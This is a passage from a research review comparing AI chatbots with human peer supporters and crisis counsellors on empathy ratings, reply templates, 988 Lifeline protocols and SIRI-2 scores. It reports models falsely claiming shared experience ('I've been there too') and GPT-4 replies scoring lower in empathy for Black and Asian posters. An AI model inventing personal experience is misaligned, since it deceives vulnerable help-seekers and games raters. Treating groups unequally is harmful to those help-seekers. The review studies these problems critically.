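Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether replies were less empathic towards some groups. They used GPT-4 to infer each poster's race from the text, and a researcher who checked 100 posts agreed with 94% of the labels. Automatic classifiers, not the clinicians, scored the replies for empathy. Peers' replies averaged 0.503 for posters who seemed White or whose race was unclear, 0.447 for those who seemed Black and 0.439 for those who seemed Asian. GPT-4's replies showed similar or larger gaps, scoring 2 to 15% lower for Black posters (the upper figure is 13% in the abstract) and 5 to 17% lower for Asian posters, depending on the prompt and the comparison group.

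These gaps may have more to do with what people posted about than with their race. To separate the two, the researchers took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added details suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Average empathy scores then ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 for GPT-4's replies and from 0.34 to 0.54 for replies from paid online workers. The race cue alone therefore had little effect on GPT-4, and less than it had on the workers. For real posts, the gap in GPT-4's replies was no longer statistically significant when the researchers told it to consider the poster's race, gender and age.

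A single average for "AI" or "peers" can hide such differences. If the gaps are real, a chatbot could be more empathic than peers on average and still treat some groups of help-seekers worse than others.

### When the message is about suicidal thoughts

Young, Jawara and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People*, found that the preference for AI reversed when the topic was suicidal thoughts. They showed 622 Americans aged 18 to 24 four real messages from young people, about relationships, self-expression, physical health and suicidal thoughts. Each message came with four unlabelled replies. One was the reply a peer had actually sent, one came from a clinical psychologist, and one came from the free version of ChatGPT in May 2023. A researcher wrote the fourth, which was meant to sound like an adult mentor, using training materials from Crisis Text Line, a service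 that supports people in crisis by text message.

Raters liked ChatGPT's reply best on every topic except suicidal thoughts. On relationships, they gave it a liking score of 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for the peer's reply. They found the peer's reply terse, and one called it "harsh and rude". On suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT's reply came last with 2.82, behind those of all three humans. Raters also found it the least helpful and the most inappropriate. The mentor's reply came first with 3.59, and the peer's came second, even though raters thought it was superficial and like something an AI would write.

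The study used one ChatGPT reply per topic, so the reversal depends on a single text, which may have been close to a refusal. Comments in the University of Michigan's account of the study support this reading, since they describe honesty about the limits of AI's help as good but in need of careful phrasing after a sensitive disclosure. Gabriel and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4 not to say "I'm unable to provide the help that you need", a stock answer from OpenAI's models at the time. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts could easily take that sentence as a rejection.

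The result is therefore weak evidence about what current chatbots would score. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* compared the text of peer and AI replies to suicidal posts and found the AI replies coherent and relevant, but wordier than the peers'. The more lasting finding may be that the mentor's reply, which was built on crisis training, came first on a topic that training was designed for. In Toronto, by contrast, volunteers from a phone line scored no better than laypeople on vignettes that apparently involved no emergency.

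Young and colleagues' raters didn't know one of the replies came from an AI. Many young people are wary of AI crisis support when asked about it openly. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* asked young adults to imagine getting help with suicidal thoughts from an automated text service. They liked how accessible it would be but thought the lack of a human might make people feel more isolated. Peer supporters interviewed for *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025), a study in Singapore, said that AI should not simulate empathy or handle emotionally intense exchanges without human oversight.

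### Having been through it

Unlike a chatbot, a peer can have been in the same position as the person seeking support. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied how peers draw on such experience in two online communities for people caring for relatives with dementia. They read 1,000 peer replies and identified seven kinds of personal story. The most common, in 257 replies, was about dealing with doctors, care homes, insurers and the like. Others described grieving for someone who was still alive (193), passed on what had worked at home (182) or described a similar situation (160). Less often, peers admitted feeling guilty or angry, described accepting that they needed help, or warned of a danger they had underestimated.

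These stories are often useful as well as comforting. In one paraphrased example, someone who had moved their father into residential care had learned to ask about staffing, medication and how the home handles changes in behaviour. A reader facing the same move learns what to ask, and has reason to trust the advice because the writer has been through it.

Goel and colleagues then had three small AI models answer the communities' posts as a peer would. The models offered similar comfort but usually without a personal story. GPT-4o mini wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings". Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote "I've been there too", which was false. HAILEY had a similar fault. It could suggest "I know how difficult things can be at work", and one TalkLife supporter complained that its suggestions kept implying that the supporter had been through the same thing as the person posting. But supporters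 could delete such a line if it wasn't true.

Raters who don't know who wrote a reply cannot penalise it for an invented experience. On Festor and colleagues' emotional item, a false "I've been there too" could raise the score as much as a true one. Goel and colleagues similarly argue that a reply can earn high ratings for warmth while relying on experience the writer never had.

Ratings of single replies also leave out the other replies to the same post. Gabriel and colleagues collected 12,513 Reddit posts that had 70,429 replies, an average of between five and six each. One curt reply matters less if four others are kind, and one of five strangers may have lived through the same thing as the person who posted.

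Shared experience has drawbacks too. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces* found that when people posted about not belonging anywhere, peers' replies tended to mirror their distress and uncertainty. Such a reply may make a person feel less alone, but it could also convince them that things don't get better.

### Whether shared experience matters to help-seekers

Most of the evidence that shared experience matters comes from asking people. In *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, users of a peer-support app valued having others understand their feelings and experiences more than anything AI could add. One user was encouraged by the replies other users received as well as by their own. In *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People*, young people who helped design the campaign said that real stories of recovery worked best when they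 could identify with the person in them. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which family carers judged advice partly by whether the adviser had also been a carer, and told peers things they kept from their families.

People may value a peer's message partly because a human took the trouble to write it. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* asked young people about supportive messages from their care team that an AI would draft and a clinician would approve. Most disliked the idea and called it impersonal. One said "it hurt a little bit" that a teacher had used AI to write them a school recommendation. Since a clinician needn't have been through the same illness, these interviewees missed personal attention rather than shared experience.

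Peer supporters seem to share this view. *PeerPen* (2026) tested an AI writing aid with 15 people who answered posts in online mental health communities. The tool made replies less taxing to write, but participants wanted to decide for themselves what to say and worried that using AI would make their support less authentic. The researchers concluded that the value of peer support depends on more than the quality of the reply, because how someone wrote it affects what it means to the recipient.

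These answers are believable, but they come from small groups, and people who use a peer-support app have already shown that they like peers. The support people say they want also doesn't always help them. None of these studies gave help-seekers similar replies with and without a true shared experience and then compared how they felt. Live experiments such as *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) come closer, since participants talked about their own problems with either an AI or another participant. But these experiments test human company in general, and an assigned listener may never have been through anything similar.

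## What the higher-rated replies contain

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that raters preferred three AI models' replies to those of freelancers with a background in psychology, and examined the wording to find out why. They defined ten tactics for expressing empathy and marked them in 3,265 replies from six AI models and 1,290 from people. Most of the AI replies used much the same tactics in much the same order, while people's replies varied far more.

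### Ten tactics

A tactic is an identifiable move in a supportive text. The researchers took an initial list from psychological research, and three coders revised it as they read replies. (The examples below are invented.)

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Voices their own reaction | "Oh no, that's awful." |
| Validation (V) | Treats the feeling as normal or reasonable | "Anyone would be upset." |
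| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "So he left without telling you." |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises or encourages the person | "You've handled this well." |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "You couldn't have known." |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Try writing to your landlord." |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or points to a service | "Grief often disturbs sleep." |
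| Self-disclosure | Talks about their own life | "My sister did this to me too." |
| Assistance | Offers to help personally | "Call me any time." |
| Questioning | Asks about the situation or feelings | "When did it start?" |

The coders marked tactics phrase by phrase, so one sentence could contain several. In "I'm sorry you lost the flat", the first two words are emotional expression and the rest is paraphrasing. On a sample of 100 replies, the coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less on the exact sequence of tactics. Two coders' sequences for the same reply, each about eleven tactics long, differed by nearly four changes on average.

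People coded all 593 replies in the first study. The second study had 3,962 replies, too many to code by hand, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Its labels matched the human ones well for advice and self-disclosure, moderately for validation, and poorly for reappraisal, so the counts from the second study are less reliable than those from the first.

### The template

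In words, the typical AI reply starts by restating the problem and validating the feeling, sometimes after an expression of sympathy. It may add a word of encouragement. It then gives advice with supporting facts, returns to reassurance, and goes back and forth between the two. The researchers wrote this as a regular expression, a formula that programmers use to search for patterns in text:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

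Each letter stands for a tactic in the table. The caret marks the start of the reply, and square brackets mean "any of these". A plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "one or none".

Suppose someone writes: "They gave the promotion to a woman who started in March. I trained her." Here is an invented reply, phrase by phrase:

| Phrase | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
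| "I'm so sorry" | X | `X?` |
| "that you trained her and then saw her promoted over you." | P | `[PV]+` |
| "Anyone would be hurt by that." | V | `[PV]+` |
| "You clearly know the job well." | E | `[XE]?` |
| "You could ask your manager how they decided," | A | `[AIP]+` |
| "since many companies keep notes on promotions." | I | `[AIP]+` |
| "One decision doesn't make you any worse at your work." | R | `[VXER]+` |
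| "It may also help to talk to a friend." | A | `[AIP]+` |
| "You'll get through this," | E | `[VXER]+` |
| "and an early night would do you good." | A | `[AIP]+` |

The pattern covers the whole sequence, XPVEAIRAEA. If the writer added "I'm here if you want to talk", which is assistance, the pattern would cover ten of the eleven tactics, or 91%. If the reply opened with "How did you find out?" or "The same thing happened to me", it would not fit at all. A shorter reply also counts as fitting if it ends where one of the later blocks would begin.

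The next table shows how many replies fitted the template and how much of those replies it covered. The first four rows come from the first study, where the researchers found the template. The last four come from the second, where they tested it on new replies. The Reddit replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words on 1,000 posts.

| Writer | Average words | Tactics per reply | Empathy rating | Replies that fit | Share covered if they fit |
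|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 234 | 12.2 | 3.71 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 15.9 | 4.18 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 10.5 | 4.14 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 10.9 | 4.20 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users | 183 | 7.2 | not rated | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 179 | 11.3 | not rated | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | 9.3 | not rated | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | 12.0 | not rated | 59.9% | 81.1% |

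The template fits 83 to 90% of the AI replies and 40% of the human ones in the first study, and 60 to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the human ones in the second. The researchers discarded only replies with obvious signs of copying, so some of the freelancers may have used AI. If so, the true human figure in the first study would be lower than 40%.

The template is fairly loose. After the opening, its alternating blocks allow seven of the ten tactics in any order. A reply usually fails to fit because it opens differently, or because it includes a question, an offer of help or a personal story before the pattern is complete. Only 11.7% of Reddit replies fitted even the first part of the template, up to the first piece of advice or information, compared with 71.9% of GPT-4o's. So AI replies differ from those of Reddit users mainly in how they begin.

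Hundreds of people can be expected to write more varied replies than one model following one instruction. More strikingly, models from three companies used nearly the same sequence, though their wording differed. Lee and colleagues found "markedly different" styles among the models they tested, with Llama 2 the most casual. The template describes what the phrases do, so two replies can follow it without sharing a sentence.

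Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that this well-liked template helps explain why AI replies score higher. That is plausible, but they did not report whether the 40% of freelancers' replies that fitted the template scored higher than the 60% that didn't. If readers like the template itself, the freelancers' replies that fitted it should have scored close to the models' replies. The fit may also change with newer models. Qwen's fit fell from 90% to 60% between versions, though the posts and the coding method also changed.

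### Whether longer replies score higher

Reply length is the simplest alternative explanation for the chatbots' higher ratings. Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, had 30 people rate replies to nine situations, such as delivering difficult news. ChatGPT's and Claude's replies each averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, compared with 2.6 for those of British healthcare workers. Longer replies typically scored higher.

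That study can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between the chatbots' replies and the healthcare workers'. The workers were asked for four to eight sentences and answered all nine prompts in 8 to 15 minutes, for modest pay. They included nurses and doctors, but the recruitment criteria also allowed pharmacists and veterinarians. If the chatbots' replies were both longer and kinder, length would correlate with compassion even if readers did not care about length.

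The results from Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that length is not the main reason for the higher ratings. GPT-4 Turbo outscored freelancers whose replies were just as long on average, and Llama 3.1 outscored them with far fewer words. Among the three models, the one that wrote most did not score highest. Length may still matter a little, because each writer's longer replies could have scored higher than their shorter ones, and the researchers did not report testing for that.

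The number of tactics for a given length may matter more. Dividing tactics by length gives 5.2 per 100 words for the freelancers, 6.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 7.1 for Llama 3.1. The freelancers spent more words on each point, for example by explaining a suggestion at length or telling a story. A reader looking for signs of empathy will find them more often in a model's reply. Researchers could test whether this matters by cutting replies to the same length and varying only the number of tactics.

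### What compassion items reward

The opening of the template fits well with the three compassion items that Ovsyannikova and colleagues used in Toronto. A paraphrase reflects the person's emotional state almost by definition. Sympathy and validation should make a reply seem compassionate, and repeating details from the message keeps it from seeming impersonal. These links are inferred only from the items' wording.

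Nearly every reply from the models used the tactics that seem to raise scores on these items. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in all of its replies and validated in 90%, while the freelancers paraphrased in 91% of theirs. The order of the tactics by frequency was almost the same for people and models, as one would expect of models that learned from human writing. But the models used their most common tactics more consistently and rarely used any others.

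The three models seldom asked questions. GPT-4 Turbo asked one in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen2.5 in 0.9%. GPT-4 Turbo never offered personal help. (The article gives the same figures for the other two models' offers as for their questions, probably by mistake.) None of the models' replies contained self-disclosure, compared with 17.2% of freelancers' replies and 68.2% of Reddit users'. A model has no life to describe and can't help in person, so leaving out personal stories and offers of help is in one sense honest, but that doesn't justify asking so few questions.

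In the researchers' example, someone had posted about intense rage while playing a video game, which had led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo's reply expressed sympathy, called the passion for the game understandable, and gave six numbered suggestions, ending with professional help. The template covers 81% of this reply. The reply didn't include any question about how the person was or whether they were safe, which a crisis responder would want to know first.

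The instructions account for some of these differences. The researchers told the freelancers to write as a close friend, so "come and stay with me" was a natural thing to write. They told the models to act as a peer supporter and to keep to 150 words. Neither group's replies were expected to get an answer. Models ask more questions when a conversation continues. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found questions in 25 to 34% of the models' messages in real conversations, compared with 42% of human supporters' messages.

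In Toronto, GPT-4 outscored the crisis-line volunteers on the understanding scale, which gave credit for asking more about the experience. This seems hard to reconcile with a rate of 5.9%, especially as the Toronto model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 could have taken the lead without asking any questions if it scored high on the scale's other two items. The Toronto vignettes and instructions also differed and may have prompted more questions. Counting the questions in GPT-4's 50 replies and the volunteers' 50 could settle the matter.

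### How far raters agree

Compassion ratings would mean little if every reader judged the same reply differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how three experts, a group of online crowdworkers and three AI models judged 200 text conversations. The judges answered 21 questions from four sets, some existing and some new, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

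The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58, which is moderate. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts about as well (0.60). The crowdworkers agreed with them much less, with a median of 0.33 across the 21 questions. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, which does not match its table.)

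Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text. Median agreement was 0.69 both on whether the supporter encouraged the person to say more and on whether they gave unsolicited advice. On the same conversations, it was 0.43 for demonstrating understanding and 0.39 for validating emotions. Chatbots score well on understanding and validation, which are two of the three parts of perceived responsiveness, but experts find these qualities hard to judge consistently.

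Crowdworkers were more generous than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Only one of the four crowdworkers agreed. Of the other three, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one that it showed understanding, and one that it encouraged them to say more. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay readers give credit for good intentions. They also found that averaging several crowdworkers' scores did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement.

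The Toronto raters were also online participants, so their scores may have been generous in the same way. That alone would not put GPT-4 ahead, because they could have been just as generous to the human responders. It would matter to the comparison if they gave extra credit for phrases that sound kind, regardless of whether those phrases add anything, because the template is full of them.

Experts do not necessarily know better than crowdworkers what comforts people. In one of the four datasets, the people who received the replies also rated them. On six of the nine questions, the crowdworkers' scores were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11, though neither figure is high. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and recipients may both inflate their scores out of politeness, which would make the two groups' scores look more alike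 than they are.

The questions used to rate replies can matter as much as the choice of rater. On Kumar and colleagues' own questions, replies score higher for encouraging the person to say more and lower for giving unsolicited advice or talking about oneself. When Zhan and colleagues had an AI judge apply these questions to replies from a small model, Qwen3-4B, the model scored far higher than human supporters on validation (3.78 versus 1.98 out of 5), but both scored poorly on encouraging elaboration (1.64 and 1.62).

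### Reading the template for the tenth time

In most rating studies, nobody receives a second reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters each read four to eight replies, some written by people and some by models, to different people's problems. The researchers expect readers to notice the pattern only after several exchanges, but they did not test this.

The Toronto experiments may already hold some relevant data. Raters in the first three studies each scored ten GPT-4 replies in one sitting, so the researchers could check whether the tenth scored lower than the first, but they averaged the ten scores. A steady score would still leave some doubt about people who confide in a chatbot every evening, because the raters read replies to ten different strangers, while these people are told "that makes complete sense" about their own lives each time.

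Zhan and colleagues studied repetition in 322 emotional-support conversations between people and three older models, and in 50 where humans gave the support. When human supporters used a tactic, they used it again in their next message 27% of the time, compared with 50 to 56% for the models. Advice was among the tactics the models used and repeated most. Humans and models scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so the models' extra repetition was more in their tactics than in their content.

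Message length explains some of this gap. The human messages averaged 21 words and two of the ten tactics, so each tactic would have recurred about a fifth of the time if picked at random. A model that uses five tactics in every message would repeat each one half the time by chance. Zhan and colleagues partly accounted for this by checking how often a tactic appeared when the previous message had not used it. Using a tactic in one message raised its chance of appearing in the next much more for the models than for people, so the models do seem to get stuck on the same tactics. The human conversations were also an imperfect comparison because, according to Kumar and colleagues, no real person was sharing a problem in them.

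There is a little evidence that users mind the repetition. After 69 of the conversations, users answered questions about the chatbot. Those whose chatbot repeated its tactics more were less willing to use it again, with a correlation of −0.29. Repetition had weaker links, none statistically significant, with how engaged users felt, how positive they found the interaction and whether they thought they had succeeded. The researchers tested eight correlations in all. If there were no real correlations and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about a third of the time.

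Those 69 conversations came from *SENSE-7* (2025), a larger collection in which people rated a chatbot's empathy message by message. Of its 695 conversations, those with at least one message rated poor averaged 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the rest. A chatbot's empathy may decline as a conversation goes on, but a longer conversation also contains more messages that could be rated poor. According to *MATE* (2025), most earlier work on closeness to chatbots relied on surveys or interviews conducted afterwards, which can't show when during a conversation a person's view changed.

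Readers might also stop noticing the template but still benefit from it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a longer-term study of chatbots that coached people to exercise, concluded that users may struggle to tell how empathic a chatbot is, yet still benefit from one that expresses more empathy. However, exercise coaching is very different from crisis support, and the study was not designed to test repetition.

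AI replies can earn high ratings without repeating the same tactics. When Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards only for the quality of its support, its overall empathy score from the AI judge rose from 3.75 to 4.62, but its rate of repeating tactics also rose, from 57% to 67%. When they also rewarded it for changing tactics from one message to the next, the score reached 4.67 and repetition fell to 42%. This second model encouraged people to say more and gave less unsolicited advice. The researchers tested it only by having it write the next message in existing conversations. They left live trials for later because participants would have to share distressing experiences with an AI and would need safeguards such as access to human support.

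## What crisis protocols require, and why outside readers may find it less warm

GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in only about 6% of the replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed. Counsellors on the 988 Lifeline have to ask at least two questions about suicide in every conversation. Third-party raters who see a single written reply may not know that these questions are required, and may find a responder who follows the protocol colder than one who simply comforts. If so, part of the chatbots' lead over trained responders could come from raters scoring good practice lower. This is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence counts against it.

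### A conversation under the 988 protocol

Every 988 centre must follow 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which replaced 2007 rules on assessing risk and 2011 rules on callers at imminent risk. The policy's supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, divides a conversation into three phases. The counsellor first connects with the person and checks that they are safe for the moment. The counsellor then listens to the person's story, clarifies anything missing and works out a plan. Finally, the counsellor wraps up and offers to get back in touch.

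Many counsellors have also taken Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day course that more than two million people have attended. According to *The experiences of ‘Suicide Prevention Champions’ in the UK National Health Service*, ASIST aims to make people more comfortable talking about suicide and to teach them to recognise warning signs and create safety plans. The course includes role-play.

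Making contact comes first because someone who doesn't trust the counsellor may hide how much danger they are in, or hang up. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) points out that phone workers have less control than they would face to face, and that some people call because they want to keep control themselves.

A good connection also seems to help when the danger is high. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), Gould, Lake and colleagues collected reports on 491 calls to the line that later became 988, all from people crisis workers judged to be at imminent risk. When workers felt that callers were engaging with them, callers agreed to at least one step towards safety on 87% of calls, compared with 50% when engagement was low. But the same workers reported both engagement and agreement,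 and people in less danger may be easier to engage.

The counsellor must ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can word the questions themselves. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes on the phone, or within five to seven messages by text or chat. The counsellor asks about self-harm to find out whether it is safe to keep talking. The question about suicidal thoughts covers several days because a person who isn't ready to discuss today may be willing to talk about last weekend, and may then trust the counsellor enough to say more.

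Counsellors have to ask every caller about suicide because many didn't in the past. Joiner and colleagues describe a study in which researchers listened in on 1,431 calls and found that counsellors didn't ask 723 of the callers about suicide. In another, researchers phoned 801 people whom crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they first called, and only 27 of the 52 said they had told the crisis worker. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* cites earlier studies in which counsellors assessed risk with only 50 to 60% of callers, even on lines that required it.

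If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor carries out a full safety assessment. It covers desire to die, intent (such as having a plan), capability (which earlier attempts or current intoxication can increase) and buffers (such as supportive friends or reasons for living). Joiner and colleagues explain that desire alone is a weak sign of immediate danger because it is common among people who call crisis lines. Concern rises when the person also has intent or capability. According to Gould and colleagues, buffers may be decisive if the person has desire and either intent or capability, but may make no difference if the person has all three. In 2016, Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how well this model identifies people at imminent risk.

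Joiner and colleagues also see these questions as support. They argue that persistent asking is the best way to reduce a caller's isolation and despair, and that it starts the search for other ways to deal with the problem.

The counsellor and the person then put together a safety plan, ideally in writing. It lists warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people to turn to, professional help and steps to make the person's surroundings safe. They make it together because the person will have to use it later, perhaps alone and feeling worse, and it needs to fit their circumstances. For example, a plan to call a friend won't help someone who has fallen out with all of theirs.

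988 Lifeline (2024) expects counsellors to contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and the person won't or can't agree to a less invasive plan. Sending police or an ambulance against someone's wishes can traumatise them and may put them off asking for help again. Supervisors must review every call on which a counsellor requests emergency services, ideally within 72 hours.

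Even among the 491 imminent-risk calls, crisis workers sent emergency services on only 43%, and in slightly more than half of those cases they did so without the caller's collaboration. On 39% of the calls, they judged that the risk had fallen enough during the conversation that nobody needed to come. Volunteers, who took 103 of the calls, got the caller to agree to a step towards safety less often than paid staff (59% against 81%) and acted without the caller's consent more often (43% against 24%). Volunteers and paid staff may have received different kinds of calls, but the gap is another reason to be careful about treating five volunteers as "experts".

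### Where a responder could lose points

A short message has room for only a few sentences, so a question replaces something comforting. This matters less on the phone, because the counsellor can offer comfort a minute later. Counsellors can also spread questions and comfort over many short texts, but a rater who sees only one of those texts judges it as if it were all the support given.

The wording is also blunt on purpose. MHA Westchester's *Suggestions for talking with someone who is thinking of suicide*, adapted from Lifeline guidance, recommends naming suicide openly and matter-of-factly. A vaguer question, such as "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?", makes "no" the easy answer and could shame the person. But an online rater who has just read about a lost job may find the word "suicide" jarring, especially if the person in distress only hinted at it.

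Crisis training also discourages some of the reassurance and advice that chatbots readily give. In *The Ten Most Common Errors of Suicide Interventionists* (1994), Neimeyer and Pfeiffer analysed how 121 medical residents and 94 master's-level counsellors judged possible replies to suicidal remarks. Common errors included superficial reassurance, inadequate assessment of suicidal intent, and giving advice, though most of the group were still generally competent at choosing helpful replies.

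Superficial reassurance is comfort that takes too little account of what the person has said, such as "You have so much to live for" from a stranger who knows nothing about their life. It can also discourage the person from saying more, since they would have to contradict the helper to explain why things are not fine. MHA Westchester distinguishes it from hope, advising helpers to say that there are alternatives to suicide but to avoid "glib reassurance".

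Outside readers may not make this distinction. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that AI replies follow a template that alternates between advice and reassurance, so a chatbot could be rated higher for sentences that a crisis trainer would remove. Crisis counsellors also give advice, and a safety plan contains plenty of it, but they first find out what the person has already tried and would be willing to do.

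Limits on time and self-disclosure probably matter less in comparisons with chatbots. In *RAND’s Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues developed a form for observers who listen to crisis calls. It has boxes for time limits on repeat callers and for putting a caller on hold to answer someone else. Either could seem cold to the caller, but raters of written replies never see it. The protocol's phases also don't call for counsellors to share their own stories, and a reply without one could score lower on Festor and colleagues' item about "similar emotions or situations". A crisis responder might therefore score lower than a peer supporter, but a chatbot has no true story of its own to share either.

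### One message, two replies

An example shows how the same reply can do well on one set of criteria and badly on another. The message, replies and scores are all invented.

Someone writes: "My daughter hasn't answered my calls since the divorce. I go to work, come home and sit in the dark. I can't do another year of this."

The comforting reply is: "I'm so sorry. Losing touch with your daughter on top of a divorce must be heartbreaking, and anyone would be exhausted. She's lucky to have a parent who cares this much. Things will get better. You could write her a short letter, and do something kind for yourself tonight."

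A responder following the protocol replies, "It sounds very lonely, coming home to a dark house and not hearing from her. When you say you can't do another year of this, are you having thoughts of suicide?"

A third-party rater might score them like this on the three compassion items from the Toronto experiments:

| Compassion item (1 to 5) | Comforting reply | Protocol reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects the person's emotional state | 5 | 4 |
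| Is compassionate | 5 | 3 |
| Is impersonal (reversed) | 4 | 4 |
| **Compassion rating** | **4.67** | **3.67** |

The next table shows which of five practices from the Lifeline's guidance each reply at least begins:

| Practice | Comforting reply | Protocol reply |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a connection | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | No | Yes |
| Asks about self-harm today | No | No |
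| Clarifies what the person means | No | Yes |
| Starts a plan together with the person | No | No |
| **Practices begun** | **1 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

The comforting reply scores a full point higher on compassion, but its writer treats "I can't do another year of this" as tiredness. It may be only that, but the writer hasn't checked. "Things will get better" is superficial reassurance, because the writer can't know whether the daughter will ever call back.

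The protocol reply also begins only three of the practices. A counsellor would ask about self-harm in the next message and turn to a plan much later. The Lifeline does not score single messages this way. The guide includes a checklist with items such as "Established rapport", but supervisors use it to review whole conversations that led to an emergency dispatch.

A short addition could also make the protocol reply warmer. If it opened with "I'm so sorry. I'm glad you wrote", the rater might raise its score for being compassionate from 3 to 5, which would bring its compassion rating to 4.33, and it would still ask about suicide. If outside readers do rate protocol-guided replies lower, the lack of kind words may be a bigger reason than the question.

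### The SIRI-2 test

The revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) is psychologists' standard test of whether people can tell good replies to suicidal remarks from bad ones. It contains 24 remarks from an imaginary client, each followed by possible replies from two helpers. In one item, the client doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die. One helper remarks on how isolated the client seems, and the other asks why the client thinks nobody cares any more. Test-takers rate each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

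The final score is the sum of the differences between those ratings and the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better. If the experts' average rating for a reply is 1.6 and the test-taker rates it 3, that adds 1.4 points. The best possible score is 12.9 rather than zero, presumably because test-takers must use whole numbers while the experts' averages are mostly fractions.

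McBain, Cantor and colleagues gave the test to three chatbots in mid-2024 and compared the chatbots' scores with people's scores from earlier studies (*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, 2025). The table shows some of the scores, from best to worst.

| Who took the test | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| Master's-level counsellors after suicide training, US | 41.0 |
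| Doctoral students in clinical psychology, US | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Front-line health workers after training, UK | 46.4 |
| Experienced volunteers on a suicide line, Belgium | 47.5 |
| School staff after training, US | 49.9 |
| General practitioners, Belgium | 51.1 |
| School staff before training, US | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| Master's-level counsellors before training, US | 54.7 |
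| Front-line health workers before training, UK | 56.8 |
| General practitioners, Italy | 91.1 |

Two of the three chatbots therefore matched or beat many health professionals. These models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The human scores come from several countries and date back as far as 1997, so small differences are hard to interpret.

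All three chatbots overrated the replies compared with the experts, ChatGPT by an average of 0.87 points, Gemini by 0.73 and Claude by 0.61. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. The published averages imply that overrating accounts for about 95% of ChatGPT's total distance from the experts, 90% of Claude's and 82% of Gemini's. The chatbots mostly agreed with the experts about which replies were better, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.96, but were less likely than the experts to call a reply inappropriate. Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers also gave higher ratings than experts, although they judged different conversations on different questions.

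A good SIRI-2 score shows that someone can judge replies, but not that they can write them. McBain and colleagues make this point about chatbots, and it also applies to people. Neimeyer and Oppenheimer, in *Concurrent and Predictive Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*, found that scores on the original SIRI correlated with scores on another test of counselling skills, but neither test's scores correlated with ratings made after a personal interview.

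### What training changes

Training often improves SIRI scores, but not always. The American counsellors in the table improved by nearly 14 points and the British health workers by about 10, while the school staff improved by only 3. Neimeyer, Fortner and Melby found in *Personal and Professional Factors and Suicide Intervention Skills* that counsellors with more training and experience of suicidal clients did better. In *Reliability and Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory* (1992), experienced crisis volunteers outscored inexperienced ones, and trainee teachers improved after a course on suicide intervention.

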